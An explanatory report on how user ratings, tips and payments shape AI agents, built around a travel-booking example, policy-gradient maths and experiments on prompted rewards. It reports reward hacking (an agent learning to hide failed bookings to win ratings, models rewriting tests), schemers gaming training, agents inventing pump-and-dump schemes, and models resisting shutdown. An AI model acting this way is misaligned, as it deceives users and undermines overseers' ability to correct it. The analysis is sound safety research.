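# How user ratings, payments and other outside rewards shape the behaviour of AI agents

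## What is a third-party reward signal?

A third-party reward signal is any rating, payment, approval or promise of reward that reaches an AI agent from someone other than the company that trained it. Examples include a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, a tip, a sales commission, a reputation score on a marketplace, a programmer's decision to keep or delete code the agent wrote, and a stranger's offer of money in an email the agent opens. Some of these signals change how an agent behaves and many have no effect, depending less on the size of the reward than on how it reaches the agent.

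### Agents, models and the people around them

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, using websites or delegating work to other agents. An agent contains an AI model, which is the program that turns inputs into outputs. The rest is mostly ordinary software. Tools are programs the model can call, such as a search engine or a payment form. The context is the text the model has available at a given moment, made up of its instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the tools returned. Many agents also have a memory, which is a set of notes that the software saves and puts back into the context in later sessions.

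A model's weights are the stored numbers that determine how it behaves. They change during training but not during ordinary use. The weights determine the agent's policy, which is the probability that it takes each action in a given situation. For example, if a traveller wants a room in Lisbon, the agent might book the first suitable hotel with probability 0.7 and ask about the budget with probability 0.3. The situation includes everything in the agent's context, so one extra line of text can lead to quite different behaviour under the same policy. An outsider who wants different behaviour therefore has to change the policy or the situation.

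The developer is the organisation that trains the model and sets its training objective. The operator is the business or person who deploys the model in a product and instructs it there, and the user is whoever gives the agent its tasks. One firm can fill all three roles. Companies also use these terms differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, uses "developer" to mean a customer who builds on OpenAI's models, which this report calls an operator.

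A principal is a party on whose behalf the agent is meant to act. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), in which Anthropic sets out the character it intends for its Claude models, counts Anthropic, operators and users as principals because the model should give weight to their instructions. It distinguishes them from third parties in a conversation, whose interests the model should consider without working for them.

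A user is a principal, but for rewards the useful distinction is between the developer who set the training objective and everyone else, including the user. The developer doesn't choose what a particular user will reward. A traveller may well give top marks to an agent that says a 35-minute connection will be fine, and then miss the plane. Much of the difficulty of the subject comes from the fact that a user's approval is evidence of what a principal wants, but also an outside reward that can lead the agent to serve that principal less well.

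Developers have rules for conflicts between these parties. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, with its own rules above the operator's and the operator's above the user's. Text returned by a tool, such as a hotel's web page, has no authority. This ranking doesn't determine how much a thumbs-down should count, because a thumbs-down contains no instruction.

### Training reward and how it goes wrong

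Reinforcement learning is training that uses scores to shape behaviour. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI gives the model a prompt, rates its responses according to a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The rating is the training reward, a number that the learning algorithm uses to adjust the model's behaviour, and the model receives nothing it could keep or spend.

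The reward usually combines several signals. OpenAI lists whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its *Model Spec* and liked by users, and it notes that the relative weighting of these signals shapes the model's final behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give three reasons why companies want to make more use of user feedback. It is free, whereas paid annotators are expensive. It lines up with commercial interests, because satisfied users come back. It could also let a model adapt to each person's preferences.

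No score captures everything the developer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) writes the true objective, which nobody observes directly, as $r^*$ and the measured substitute as $\tilde{r}$, a proxy built from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks. Training optimises $\tilde{r}$, and reward hacking occurs when this shifts the model towards outputs that score well on $\tilde{r}$ but do worse on $r^*$. Similarly, a call-centre worker who earns a bonus for every closed call can hang up on difficult callers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a language model that learns to write long explanations because its scoring system associates length with quality.

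Reward hacking is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, in the context of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. For example, when British schools were judged by the number of pupils with at least a C in their GCSE exams, they concentrated on pupils at the border between C and D, and the number became a poorer guide to how well everyone else was learning.

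*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* explains that early in training, a high proxy score does go with real quality. The two diverge later, when optimisation has pushed the model into unusual outputs whose scores depend mostly on superficial features. So showing that a user rating tracks good service today, under light optimisation, doesn't show that it will still do so under heavier optimisation.

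### A travel-booking agent

Suppose a travel site licenses a model from a developer and deploys it as a booking agent. A traveller asks for three nights in Lisbon below a certain price. The agent searches, compares hotels, calls the site's booking tool and reports back. The traveller can then rate the conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and add a tip. The hotel pays the site a commission on every room the agent books there.

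The rating here is similar to the one in a simulated assistant that Williams and colleagues built, where the user rates the agent but cannot see its calls to the booking tool. The traveller rates the agent before the trip and can judge only what it reported, so a false confirmation looks the same as a true one. In the notation above, $\tilde{r}$ is the thumbs-up and $r^*$ is something like a room that exists, at a fair price, in a place the traveller enjoys.

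Unlike the traveller, the hotel isn't a principal, so it has no authority to instruct the agent. It wants a particular outcome, which may not suit the traveller.

### Five routes from signal to behaviour

Sorting reward signals by the route through which they act is more useful than sorting them into ratings, tips and commissions, because those categories are a poor guide to what happens to the agent.

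| Route | What the signal acts on | Example from the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training | The weights | The developer adds travellers' ratings to the training reward for the next version |
| 2. Context or memory | The text the model reads before it acts | The software saves a note that this traveller gave a thumbs-down to a hostel |
| 3. Resources or permissions | What the agent is able to do | After a run of well-rated bookings, the site lets the agent spend larger sums without asking |
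| 4. Selection | Which model people keep, buy or deploy | The site tries two models and keeps the one that brings in more commission |
| 5. Expectation | The agent's choice, before any reward arrives | The agent picks the hotel that it predicts will earn it a high rating |

A signal used in training can change the model for everyone who uses it. OpenAI trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. A signal in the model's context acts faster and more locally. Praise halfway through a task, for example, becomes part of the model's input but doesn't change its weights. The effect ends when the text drops out of the context, unless the software has saved it to memory.

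AI agents are mostly not yet rewarded with resources or permissions. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, lists what a company could adjust according to an agent's record: the size of the model it runs on, the computation it may spend on thinking, its memory, its access to tools, its priority in the queue, and how often it is audited. Most of these can already be adjusted in current products, but the user sets the permissions once and pays for the service tier, and the agent neither gains nor loses anything by its conduct. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) discusses a more extreme possibility, the "self-sovereign" agent, which no human directs and which acquires the computing resources to run itself, for instance through economic transactions. Such an agent could depend on a tip to keep running.

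Selection changes which model is in use without changing any model's weights. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small share of users and looks at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Favourable results count towards release. This process favours whatever behaviour users liked, whether or not the model has any information about it. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, applies the same reasoning to the motivations inside a model. It argues that some motivations lead to behaviour that gets a model deployed, and that those motivations end up with influence in deployment.

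Expectation works differently, because no reward has to arrive. It depends on the agent being a reward-seeker, one that chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI defined reward-seeking as a model representing its grader and conditioning its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The model might want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The grader that such an agent has in mind need not be its developer. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises the possibility of "remote incentives", which an outsider offers without gaining access to the developer's systems.

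A single payment can affect an agent's behaviour by several of these routes, or by none. By default, the traveller's tip goes into the site's bank account and doesn't change the agent's next booking. The site might instead write "you received a tip" into the agent's memory, or spend the money on a larger model for it. It might renew its contract with the developer because tips are up, or give the developer the tipping data to use for training. The agent might also have been trying to get a tip from the start. Each of these possibilities would need separate evidence, since showing that one happens does little to show that the others do.

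### When is a signal an incentive?

A third-party reward signal is an incentive for the agent only if something in the agent's weights, context, permissions or prospects depends on it. If the hotel's commission moves between two companies at the end of the month and affects none of these, it is not an incentive for the agent. It may still be a strong incentive for the travel site, which may respond by instructing the agent to favour partner hotels. The agent would then be acting on the site's instruction rather than on an incentive of its own.

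Under Su's strict test, a lever is an incentive only if the agent's policy uses it in deciding what to do; otherwise it is "accounting". The test has three conditions. First, the principal must be able to set the lever, and the agent must be able to observe it when deciding. Second, the lever must depend on verified outcomes. Third, it must affect what the agent can do or gain, so a budget the agent cannot spend is not an incentive, however large it is.

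Requiring verified outcomes seems too strict for a definition. In Su's own mathematical model, an agent that gets a bonus for reporting success will report success whether or not it succeeded. That bonus is still an incentive, though a bad one. Verification is better understood as a condition for the reward to produce good work, and the other two conditions as what determines whether it changes behaviour at all.

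*How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability for AI agents, proposes a similar pair of conditions. It argues that fines, liability or loss of assets would influence a competent agent even if nobody had trained it on them, provided that they help or hinder the agent's goals and that it learns of them while it is running. For the booking agent, the condition about goals matters most. An agent whose goal is to find the cheapest decent room could know about the commission and still have no reason to act on it, but a discount that the hotel passes on to the traveller would influence its choice at once because it lowers the price of the room.

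A change in behaviour isn't enough to establish an incentive, either. After a thumbs-down for a hostel, the agent may book a hotel next time because it has learned that this traveller dislikes hostels. It would do the same if the traveller had mentioned the dislike in passing, so the rating works here as information about the task. To separate this effect from an incentive, an experimenter has to hold the information fixed and vary only the reward. This means giving the agent everything it would have learned from the rating, then testing whether the prospect of being rated still shifts the 0.7 and the 0.3.

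Training and selection can both make an agent behave as if it were responding to an incentive, even if it has never observed the reward and has no goal connected with it. Tests of what the agent knows and wants when it decides will miss these effects. The travellers' ratings might not act as a reward for the agent booking rooms today, but if the developer trains on them, they could cause its successor to lie about a failed booking.

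## How does a training reward differ from money?

A training reward is a number in a formula that changes a model's weights. Money is something a person or firm can hold and use, and it changes behaviour when someone expects to get it. Both are called rewards, and people usually get the payment and the change in habits together. A waiter who gets a big tip after recommending the fish has the money and is also more likely to recommend the fish tomorrow. With an AI agent, either can happen without the other.

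### The policy-gradient update

The algorithms that popularised reinforcement learning for language models are policy-gradient methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models from people's preferences, gives the core that they share. With the learning rate written in, it is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

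Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\Delta\theta$ is the change that one update makes to them. At step $t$ the agent was in situation $s_t$ and took action $a_t$, to which its policy gave probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ has one entry for each weight, giving the direction and relative size of the change that would make the action more likely. The number $\Psi_t$ measures how well things turned out, and in the simplest case it is the reward itself. The learning rate $\alpha$ is a positive number that scales the update.

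In each update, the agent picks an action at random according to its policy, and a person or a program scores the result. The algorithm then computes the gradient for that action, multiplies it by the score and the learning rate, and adds the product to the weights. A positive score makes the action more likely in similar situations, a negative score makes it less likely, and a score of zero leaves the weights unchanged.

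The logarithm comes from the derivation. The developer wants to raise $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$, the average total reward $R$ over all the episodes $\tau$ that the agent might go through. That average depends partly on the world, for instance on whether the hotel's website is working, and nobody has a formula for the world. But the probability $p_\theta(\tau)$ of an episode satisfies $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$, and so

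$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The developer can estimate the right-hand side by letting the agent act many times and averaging. The probability of an episode is a product of the agent's probabilities and the world's. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the world's terms have zero gradient because they don't depend on the weights.

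The reward $R$ is only a number, and the update doesn't record who gave it or why. A thumbs-up from a happy traveller therefore changes the weights in the same way as a clerical error that put a 1 in the wrong row. Many developers also treat a whole reply as one action, so a thumbs-up reinforces every part of it, including parts the user never noticed.

### One rating and one tip

Suppose the travel site's agent fails to book the room in Lisbon. It can tell the traveller or hide the failure, and at first it does each with probability 0.5. Each option has a logit, a raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability:

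$$\pi(\text{hide}) = \frac{e^{\theta_{\text{hide}}}}{e^{\theta_{\text{hide}}} + e^{\theta_{\text{tell}}}}$$

Both logits start at 0, and for simplicity they are the agent's only weights. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) analyses this kind of learner, which repeatedly picks one of several options and observes the reward only for that option. In the simplest version, each update raises the chosen option's logit by $\alpha(1-\pi)R$ and lowers every other option's logit by $\alpha\pi R$, where $\pi$ is the probability, before the update, of the option whose logit is changing.

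The agent happens to hide the failure. The traveller, who sees a confirmation and no sign of trouble, gives a thumbs-up, which the developer records as a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, the update is:

$$\theta_{\text{hide}} = 0 + 1 \times (1 - 0.5) \times 1 = +0.5$$

$$\theta_{\text{tell}} = 0 - 1 \times 0.5 \times 1 = -0.5$$

$$\pi(\text{hide}) = \frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5} + e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.73$$

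Now suppose the traveller instead leaves a tip of 5 euros, and nobody uses it in the training update. Both logits stay at 0 and the probability of hiding stays at 0.5, as they would with a tip of 5,000 euros. If the developer recorded the tip as a reward of 1, the probability would rise to 0.73 again, even if the payment later failed.

If the agent hides a second failure and gets another thumbs-up, its probability of hiding the next one rises from 0.73 to about 0.82, and the increases keep shrinking as the probability approaches 1. Real training takes many more steps, each much smaller. Mei and colleagues proved that with a constant learning rate, such a learner almost surely converges on the option with the highest average reward, provided that no two options have the same average. So if travellers rate hidden failures higher on average than disclosed ones, this agent will end up hiding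 nearly all of them. The theorem covers one choice repeated indefinitely, but a language model uses the same billions of weights in every situation, so an update after a failed booking may also change what it tells people about refunds.

Most practical methods subtract a baseline $b$, such as the average reward in the batch, from the reward $R$ and use the result as the score. This makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) gives the change in each of the two logits, before multiplying by the learning rate, as $(R-b)(\mathbb{I}-\pi)$, where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the other.

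Suppose travellers give a reward of 1 for a hidden failure and 0.2 for an honest report, because a few of them appreciate the candour. If the agent does each half the time, its average reward is 0.6. When it is honest and receives 0.2, its score is $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$. The logit for telling falls by 0.2 and the logit for hiding rises by 0.2, so the probability of hiding rises from 0.5 to about 0.60. The agent becomes less honest even though it received a positive reward for honesty. Money is different because a 20-cent tip is worth 20 cents however much other people tip, even if it disappoints the waiter.

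### What each one needs in order to work

| | Training reward | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it? | Nobody. The learning algorithm uses the number | Whoever controls the account, at present usually the operator or the developer |
| Can the recipient store, spend or transfer it? | No, though the developer can keep the ratings and train on them again | Yes |
| Must the agent know of it? | No | Yes, if it is to work as an incentive |
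| When does it act? | After the choice, by changing later choices | Before the choice, through expectation |
| Can the agent refuse it? | It can't refuse the update, but it may be able to influence which behaviour gets rewarded | Yes, if it has a say in the deal |

A training reward has no fixed zero point. When developers train on human preferences, they usually fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The standard version gives answer $i$ a score $r_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers it to answer $j$ at $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the prediction depends only on the difference between scores, adding a million to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, whereas adding a million euros to everyone's pay would have real effects.

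Money has to be anticipated to motivate behaviour. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* defines motivation as the state in which an animal anticipates a reward and works for it. The animal also needs some reason to want the reward, and it is not obvious why people want banknotes, which have no biological value. *Money as tool, money as drug* (2006) offers two explanations. People want money as a tool for getting things that do have biological value, and money can also act somewhat like a drug, which imitates a natural incentive without bringing its benefits.

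The tool explanation applies to any agent that has a use for money. The drug explanation applies to an agent only if something in its weights makes it seek money for its own sake. A model could conceivably have learned to do this from human writing, but the booking agent's job is no reason to assume that it did.

A training reward works without any of this. The agent in the example became more likely to hide failures without expecting or wanting a rating, or knowing what one is. It would have changed in the same way even if it had disliked the thumbs-up.

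The last row of the table needs a qualification, because an agent that understands its own training can choose what to do while the developer is scoring it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training selects for different motives, discusses "schemers", which want influence after training to achieve some further goal. A schemer may earn high rewards on purpose so that training doesn't change that goal. It still can't refuse the update, but it has some control over what the update reinforces.

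### Does a rewarded agent come to want reward?

The formula shows how a reward changes the weights, but not what sort of agent results. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes reward-based training as "optimizing the AI to act in order to maximize" the reward it expects to receive in future. Read literally, this means the booking agent would come to book rooms for the sake of ratings.

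Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that training an agent with reward doesn't necessarily make it a reward optimiser, which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. He asks the reader to imagine a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations running in the robot at the time, which are mostly about rubbish and bins. Later the robot learns that the button changes its weights, and that it could press the button itself. Turner thinks it has no particular reason to, because training has strengthened computations that steer towards tidy rooms, and a robot that rewired itself to care about buttons would tidy fewer rooms.

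Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because it selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours a robot that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced animals that want food and company.

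He doesn't think convergence theorems close the gap either. These theorems show that a learner will eventually find the best-rewarded behaviour, but they generally depend on the learner trying everything. The learner that Mei and colleagues studied, for example, samples every option infinitely often. A real-world agent that tried everything even once would soon destroy itself, and a reward can't strengthen an action the agent never takes.

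The booking agent's move from 0.5 to 0.73 could therefore reflect quite different changes inside a real model. The update might strengthen a habit of reporting success, a wish to keep travellers happy, or a wish for thumbs-ups. The three would look the same during training, but if a stranger offered the agent a thousand thumbs-ups for cancelling the reservation, only an agent that wanted thumbs-ups would have a reason to accept.

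Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without building an explicit model of what actions lead to. His critics reply that capable agents won't be model-free. A model-based learner predicts the outcome of each action and picks the one with the best predicted reward, so it does pursue reward. Turner accepts this when the agent's behaviour comes mostly from this search for reward. The critics add that people plan in this way when a decision matters, and that a language model trained on human writing may have learned to plan too, even if a model-free algorithm updated it, because the training method doesn't determine how the trained network makes its choices.

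This seems right but incomplete, because planning needs a goal and that goal need not be reward. People plan, and they also turn down the offer of a machine that would give them nothing but pleasant experiences. Critics can say that people pursue reward badly and that a smarter planner would do it better, while Turner's side can say that people pursue what they learned to care about through rewards. Human behaviour fits both explanations fairly well, so it does little to settle the disagreement.

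Another reply did partly change Turner's mind. His original argument assumed that an agent would form its goals before it had any notion of reward. But language models have already read a great deal about reward when they start reinforcement learning, so they can reason about how to get it from the start, and the first update can strengthen that reasoning. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner withdraws the argument and says he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. He notes that most reward hacking consists of finding unintended solutions, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, and that a Claude model which Anthropic nudged towards rewriting its own reward function did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

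A commenter on the essay takes a middle position, suggesting that models like OpenAI's o3 seem to aim to "solve the task" and to interpret the task as something closer to what gets rewarded than to what the user meant. Solving the task in this sense can include tampering with test code. Such a model wouldn't necessarily seize control of its reward signal, but it could be dangerous for similar reasons.

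The strongest argument for expecting agents to seek reward seems to be that the motive is so general. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares an agent with one general motive, such as getting reward, to an agent with a patchwork of narrow ones. In an unfamiliar task, none of the narrow motives may be suitable, while the general motive still directs the agent to whatever would score well. Training on each such task therefore strengthens the general motive, much as a language model learns rules of grammar instead of memorising sentences. The essay also gives a counterargument: developers may use so few kinds of reward that one narrow motive for each is enough. Developers also test models before release, and can expose a pure reward-seeker by offering a high reward for obvious misconduct, which it would take.

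Whether an agent wants reward depends on how varied its training was, what it knew beforehand and how it was tested. Knowing the update rule isn't enough to settle the question. That takes experiments, which researchers have started to run.

### Incentives without training

*How to Count AIs*, a work on legal liability, considers agents already at work. It argues that fines would influence them because they adapt to obstacles. If a tool doesn't work, an agent looks for another one, and if old hardware makes a job slow, it moves the job to the cloud. A fine is one more cost for the agent to adapt to. The argument doesn't require consciousness, and a footnote notes that even bacteria change course when the nutrients around them change.

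This is compatible with Turner's position. Turner's robot has no interest in its training reward, but it might well accept an offer of more bins.

The article argues that money affects almost any goal an agent might have, because agents need resources, above all computing power, to achieve anything. That is plausible for an agent that runs for months and manages its own budget, but much less so for the booking agent, which has no account, can't buy anything for itself and finishes its work when the room is booked. The article partly concedes this by proposing "A-corps", companies owned by people and run by AIs, so that AI agents would have property to use and to lose.

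An agent must be informed of the consequence and also connect it with its own action. The article points sceptics to an online simulation in which language models adjust their behaviour as expected legal payoffs change. This is relevant evidence, but a model told about a heavier fine could change its behaviour because the fine would obstruct its goal, or because the text indicates what a well-behaved agent should do. A simulation that varies both together can't show which explanation is right.

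The consequence also has to fall on the right agent. In the article's example of identical twins, Anna gets the blame for everything she or Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. This problem is much worse with AI agents because they can be copied. Suppose the travel site suspends one copy of the booking agent for lying while a thousand others keep working. The suspension barely affects the copy's goal if that goal is for travellers to get rooms, but defeats it completely if the goal is to book the rooms itself.

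There is some evidence that such details affect how current models behave. The article cites tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which several models resisted being shut down. These models resisted more when their instructions added that this was the only copy and that it would never run again.

The article also says that training by gradient descent "bakes incentive-responses directly into the model's weights". This conflates changing an agent's weights with giving it an incentive to respond to. A developer who penalises lying during training can make an agent lie less even if it doesn't know about the penalty. When a court fines a deployed agent, the weights stay the same, so the fine's effect depends entirely on the agent's goals and knowledge.

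### How money can still matter to an agent

The simplest case is an agent whose assigned goal is money. If an operator tells an agent to run a shop at a profit, a higher price matters to the agent because profit is its task. Such a goal can lead to bad behaviour. *How to Count AIs* mentions trading agents that, without being asked, developed pump-and-dump schemes (driving up the price of a share in order to sell it). Economic models of agents paid by several parties often assume such a goal, and the assumption fits a trading agent much better than a travel assistant.

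Money can also be a means to another goal, as with the discount on the Lisbon room. Similarly, an agent with a research question and a budget to spend will care how much computing time the budget buys.

The word "tip" in a prompt can affect an agent's answer even when no money is involved. In human writing, promises of payment tend to appear alongside certain kinds of work, so a promised tip might change how long or careful an answer is without the agent expecting to be paid. Experimenters have tested such promises, but a change in the answers wouldn't by itself show that the agent wanted the money.

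The last way money can affect an agent is through the developer that trains it. The developer can hold money, spend it and plan to earn more, so ordinary incentives fully apply to it. If travellers who get cheerful reports come back and spend more, the site renews its contract, and the developer has a reason to reward cheerful reports in the next round of training. The 5-euro tip that left the probability at 0.5 could then help raise it in a later model, once enough travellers have paid and the developer has decided to give cheerful reports a reward of 1.

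## Do promises of payment change how AI agents behave?

The promise of a tip is text in an agent's context, so it could change what the agent does next even if nobody uses the tip in training and the agent's weights stay the same. Many users think offers of money make models do better, and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has claimed that models tend to do better when people threaten them.

### Tips, threats and exam questions

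Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school, tested these claims in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*. They gave five models from OpenAI and Google 198 PhD-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question 25 times under each of nine prompts. One prompt was a plain baseline, and the others added text such as a promise of a $1,000 or trillion-dollar tip for a correct answer, or a threat to punch the model or kick a puppy.

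On average, the additions made no meaningful difference. Each benchmark had 40 comparisons with the baseline. Five were statistically significant on the science questions and 10 on the engineering questions, and 14 of these 15 involved Google's two Gemini models. Most of the effects were small, and some additions made performance worse. One prompt put the question inside an email warning that the model would be shut down if it failed, and the Gemini models sometimes responded to the email instead of answering the question.

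The only notable gain was almost 10 percentage points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the engineering questions. The prompt asked the model to play an expert who needed money for a mother's cancer treatment, whose predecessor had been killed for careless work, and who would earn a billion dollars for doing well. Since the prompt included so much besides the payment, there is no reason to attribute the gain to the money, especially as a plain offer of a trillion dollars produced no comparable gain.

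On single questions the differences were much larger, with gains of up to 36 points and losses of up to 35. Some of this variation is probably noise. If a model gets a question right half the time, and each prompt has 25 trials, chance alone will produce a gap of 36 points or more about once in 65 comparisons, and Meincke and colleagues made thousands. They also found no way to predict which questions would benefit from which prompt, so a user couldn't exploit the differences even where they are real.

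### Fifty cents per correct answer

Exam questions may be a poor test of the effects of pay, because trying harder doesn't help much if you don't know the subject. Economists have tasks designed to measure effort, such as adding up numbers, counting the zeros in a table or copying out distorted text. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between February 2025 and March 2026. Each model did each task 20 times under each of five prompts.

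There were five prompts. The control prompt didn't mention pay, the second said there was no payment for good performance, and the third promised a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer. The last two repeated the unpaid and paid versions but told the model it was a human participant in an experiment.

Average accuracy was 68.1% without pay and 68.6% with it. Models posing as humans averaged 68.6% with or without pay, and the control averaged 68.5%. Each average covers 3,680 answers, so a real effect of two or three points would probably have shown up. The article's table of statistical contrasts contains p-values above 1, which is impossible, but this matters little because the differences in accuracy are so small.

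Belotti and colleagues compared the paid and unpaid prompts for each model on each task, because an average could hide models that respond to pay in opposite directions. Most differences were within 10 percentage points, or two answers out of 20, and a model that did better with pay on one task often did worse on the next. They suggest that researchers could use this lack of a consistent response to pay to catch participants who secretly use an AI to complete online experiments, since pay usually does affect human performance.

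Their explanation is that a model has no effort to adjust, because each query sets off a fixed computational process. This isn't quite true of reasoning models, which can write more or fewer intermediate steps before they answer. But the experiment left little room for them to do more, because it set models with adjustable reasoning effort to high and marked an answer wrong if it took more than 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), including the reasoning. If the promise of 50 cents had made a model reason for longer, its score might have fallen.

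### Stated motivation and actual performance

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks, ranging from explaining code to counting to a billion. The researchers then asked again with a sentence added before the task, such as a promise of $1,000 for completing it successfully. The models reported higher motivation when promised the money.

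Promising payment didn't reliably improve the models' work. GPT-4o graded the answers for quality and apparent effort, and the effects of encouraging prompts varied from model to model. In four of the five models, a prompt about losing money had more effect than one about earning it, and it consistently made answers longer. Discouraging prompts had a much more reliable effect. When the experimenters told the models that a task was meaningless, both apparent effort and quality fell.

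The promise of money therefore didn't affect stated motivation and performance in the same way, even though the two were correlated across tasks (0.33 to 0.41). Part of that correlation may have little to do with motivation, because a model that can't do a task will give it a low rating and also do it badly. The tasks included physical actions that a language model can't perform and requests that it ought to refuse, and models often explained low ratings by saying that they were incapable or that the request was unethical.

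Promises of money had a clearer effect on which tasks models chose. Nahum and colleagues presented 1,500 pairs of tasks, attached the $1,000 promise to one task in each pair, and told the models to choose one of the two and carry it out. The models chose the paid task 81.1% of the time on average, compared with 50% when neither task carried a promise. When the experimenters instead described one task as futile, the models chose it only 12.5% of the time. The software stopped the models before they began the work, so these figures show only which tasks they chose.

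### Wording compared with resources

Su argues that promises in a prompt do so little for performance because they aren't incentives. They fail all three of Su's conditions described earlier. The promised bonus has no enforceable amount (contractibility), nobody ties it to a verified outcome (contingency), and the agent can't use it for anything (consumption).

Suppose an agent picks an action $a$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$ to maximise its expected payoff $u$. If a new "incentive" leaves both $\mathcal{A}$ and $u$ unchanged, the best action stays the same. A sentence about a bonus can only change what the agent believes. Su accepts that such a sentence may still change a language model's behaviour, since models are sensitive to wording in ways unrelated to maximising a payoff.

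Su also works out when a real bonus would make effort worthwhile. Let $w$ be the bonus, $s$ the probability that somebody checks the result, $\Delta p$ the increase in the chance of success from trying harder, and $\Delta c$ the cost of trying harder. For a single task, effort pays when

$$w\,s\,\Delta p \ge \Delta c$$

Suppose the booking agent earns 10 credits of computing time for each confirmed booking, and the travel site checks half of its bookings. A thorough search uses 2 credits and raises the agent's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8, while a quick search uses none. The thorough search earns an extra $10 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 1$ credit on average, which is less than the 2 credits it uses.

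The thorough search can still be worthwhile if a failure would end all future bonuses. By Su's formula, this agent should search thoroughly if it values the next period at least a third as much as the present one. But the formula applies only if a careless agent always loses its bonuses and a careful one never does. If the agent loses them only when the site catches a failed booking, it must value the next period at least 91% as much as the present one, approximately. It is also unclear what a language model would lose by making more effort, since it gives up nothing by writing more unless the software charges it for tokens.

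Su then tested real models on 60 tasks in each of four conditions, for a total of 240 runs. The tasks were of four types, with 15 of each: finding a slot in several people's calendars, filtering tables, answering questions from documents, and planning jobs that depend on one another. A program checked the answers. Su used a neutral prompt in two conditions and, in the other two, told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success.

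The conditions also differed in resources. With fixed resources, a small DeepSeek model had 1,200 tokens for thinking and one attempt at each task. With extra resources, the software sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and gave it 3,000 tokens. Every task also got an external check and, after a failure, a second attempt with feedback.

| Wording | Resources | Verified success | Average tokens | Average cost (units) |
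|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Fixed | 0.900 | 823 | 0.82 |
| Persuasive | Fixed | 0.867 | 879 | 0.88 |
| Neutral | Extra | 1.000 | 1,103 | 3.96 |
| Persuasive | Extra | 1.000 | 1,062 | 3.71 |

When resources were fixed, persuasive wording was associated with two fewer successes out of 60, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.62). This result is weak evidence on its own, because the small model already solved everything except some scheduling tasks, and better wording could have helped with only six of those. The result agrees with the much larger tests by Meincke, Belotti and their colleagues.

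Extra resources raised success to 100% under both the neutral prompt (p = 0.032) and the persuasive one (p = 0.008). Under neutral wording, success rose from 9 of the 15 scheduling tasks to all 15. The average cost per task was 4.8 times as high, assuming that the stronger model's tokens cost four times as much. The extra resources would therefore increase value per unit of cost only if the cheap arrangement succeeded less than 21% of the time ($1/4.8 \approx 0.21$). It succeeded 90% of the time, so value per unit of cost fell from 6.64 to 1.62.

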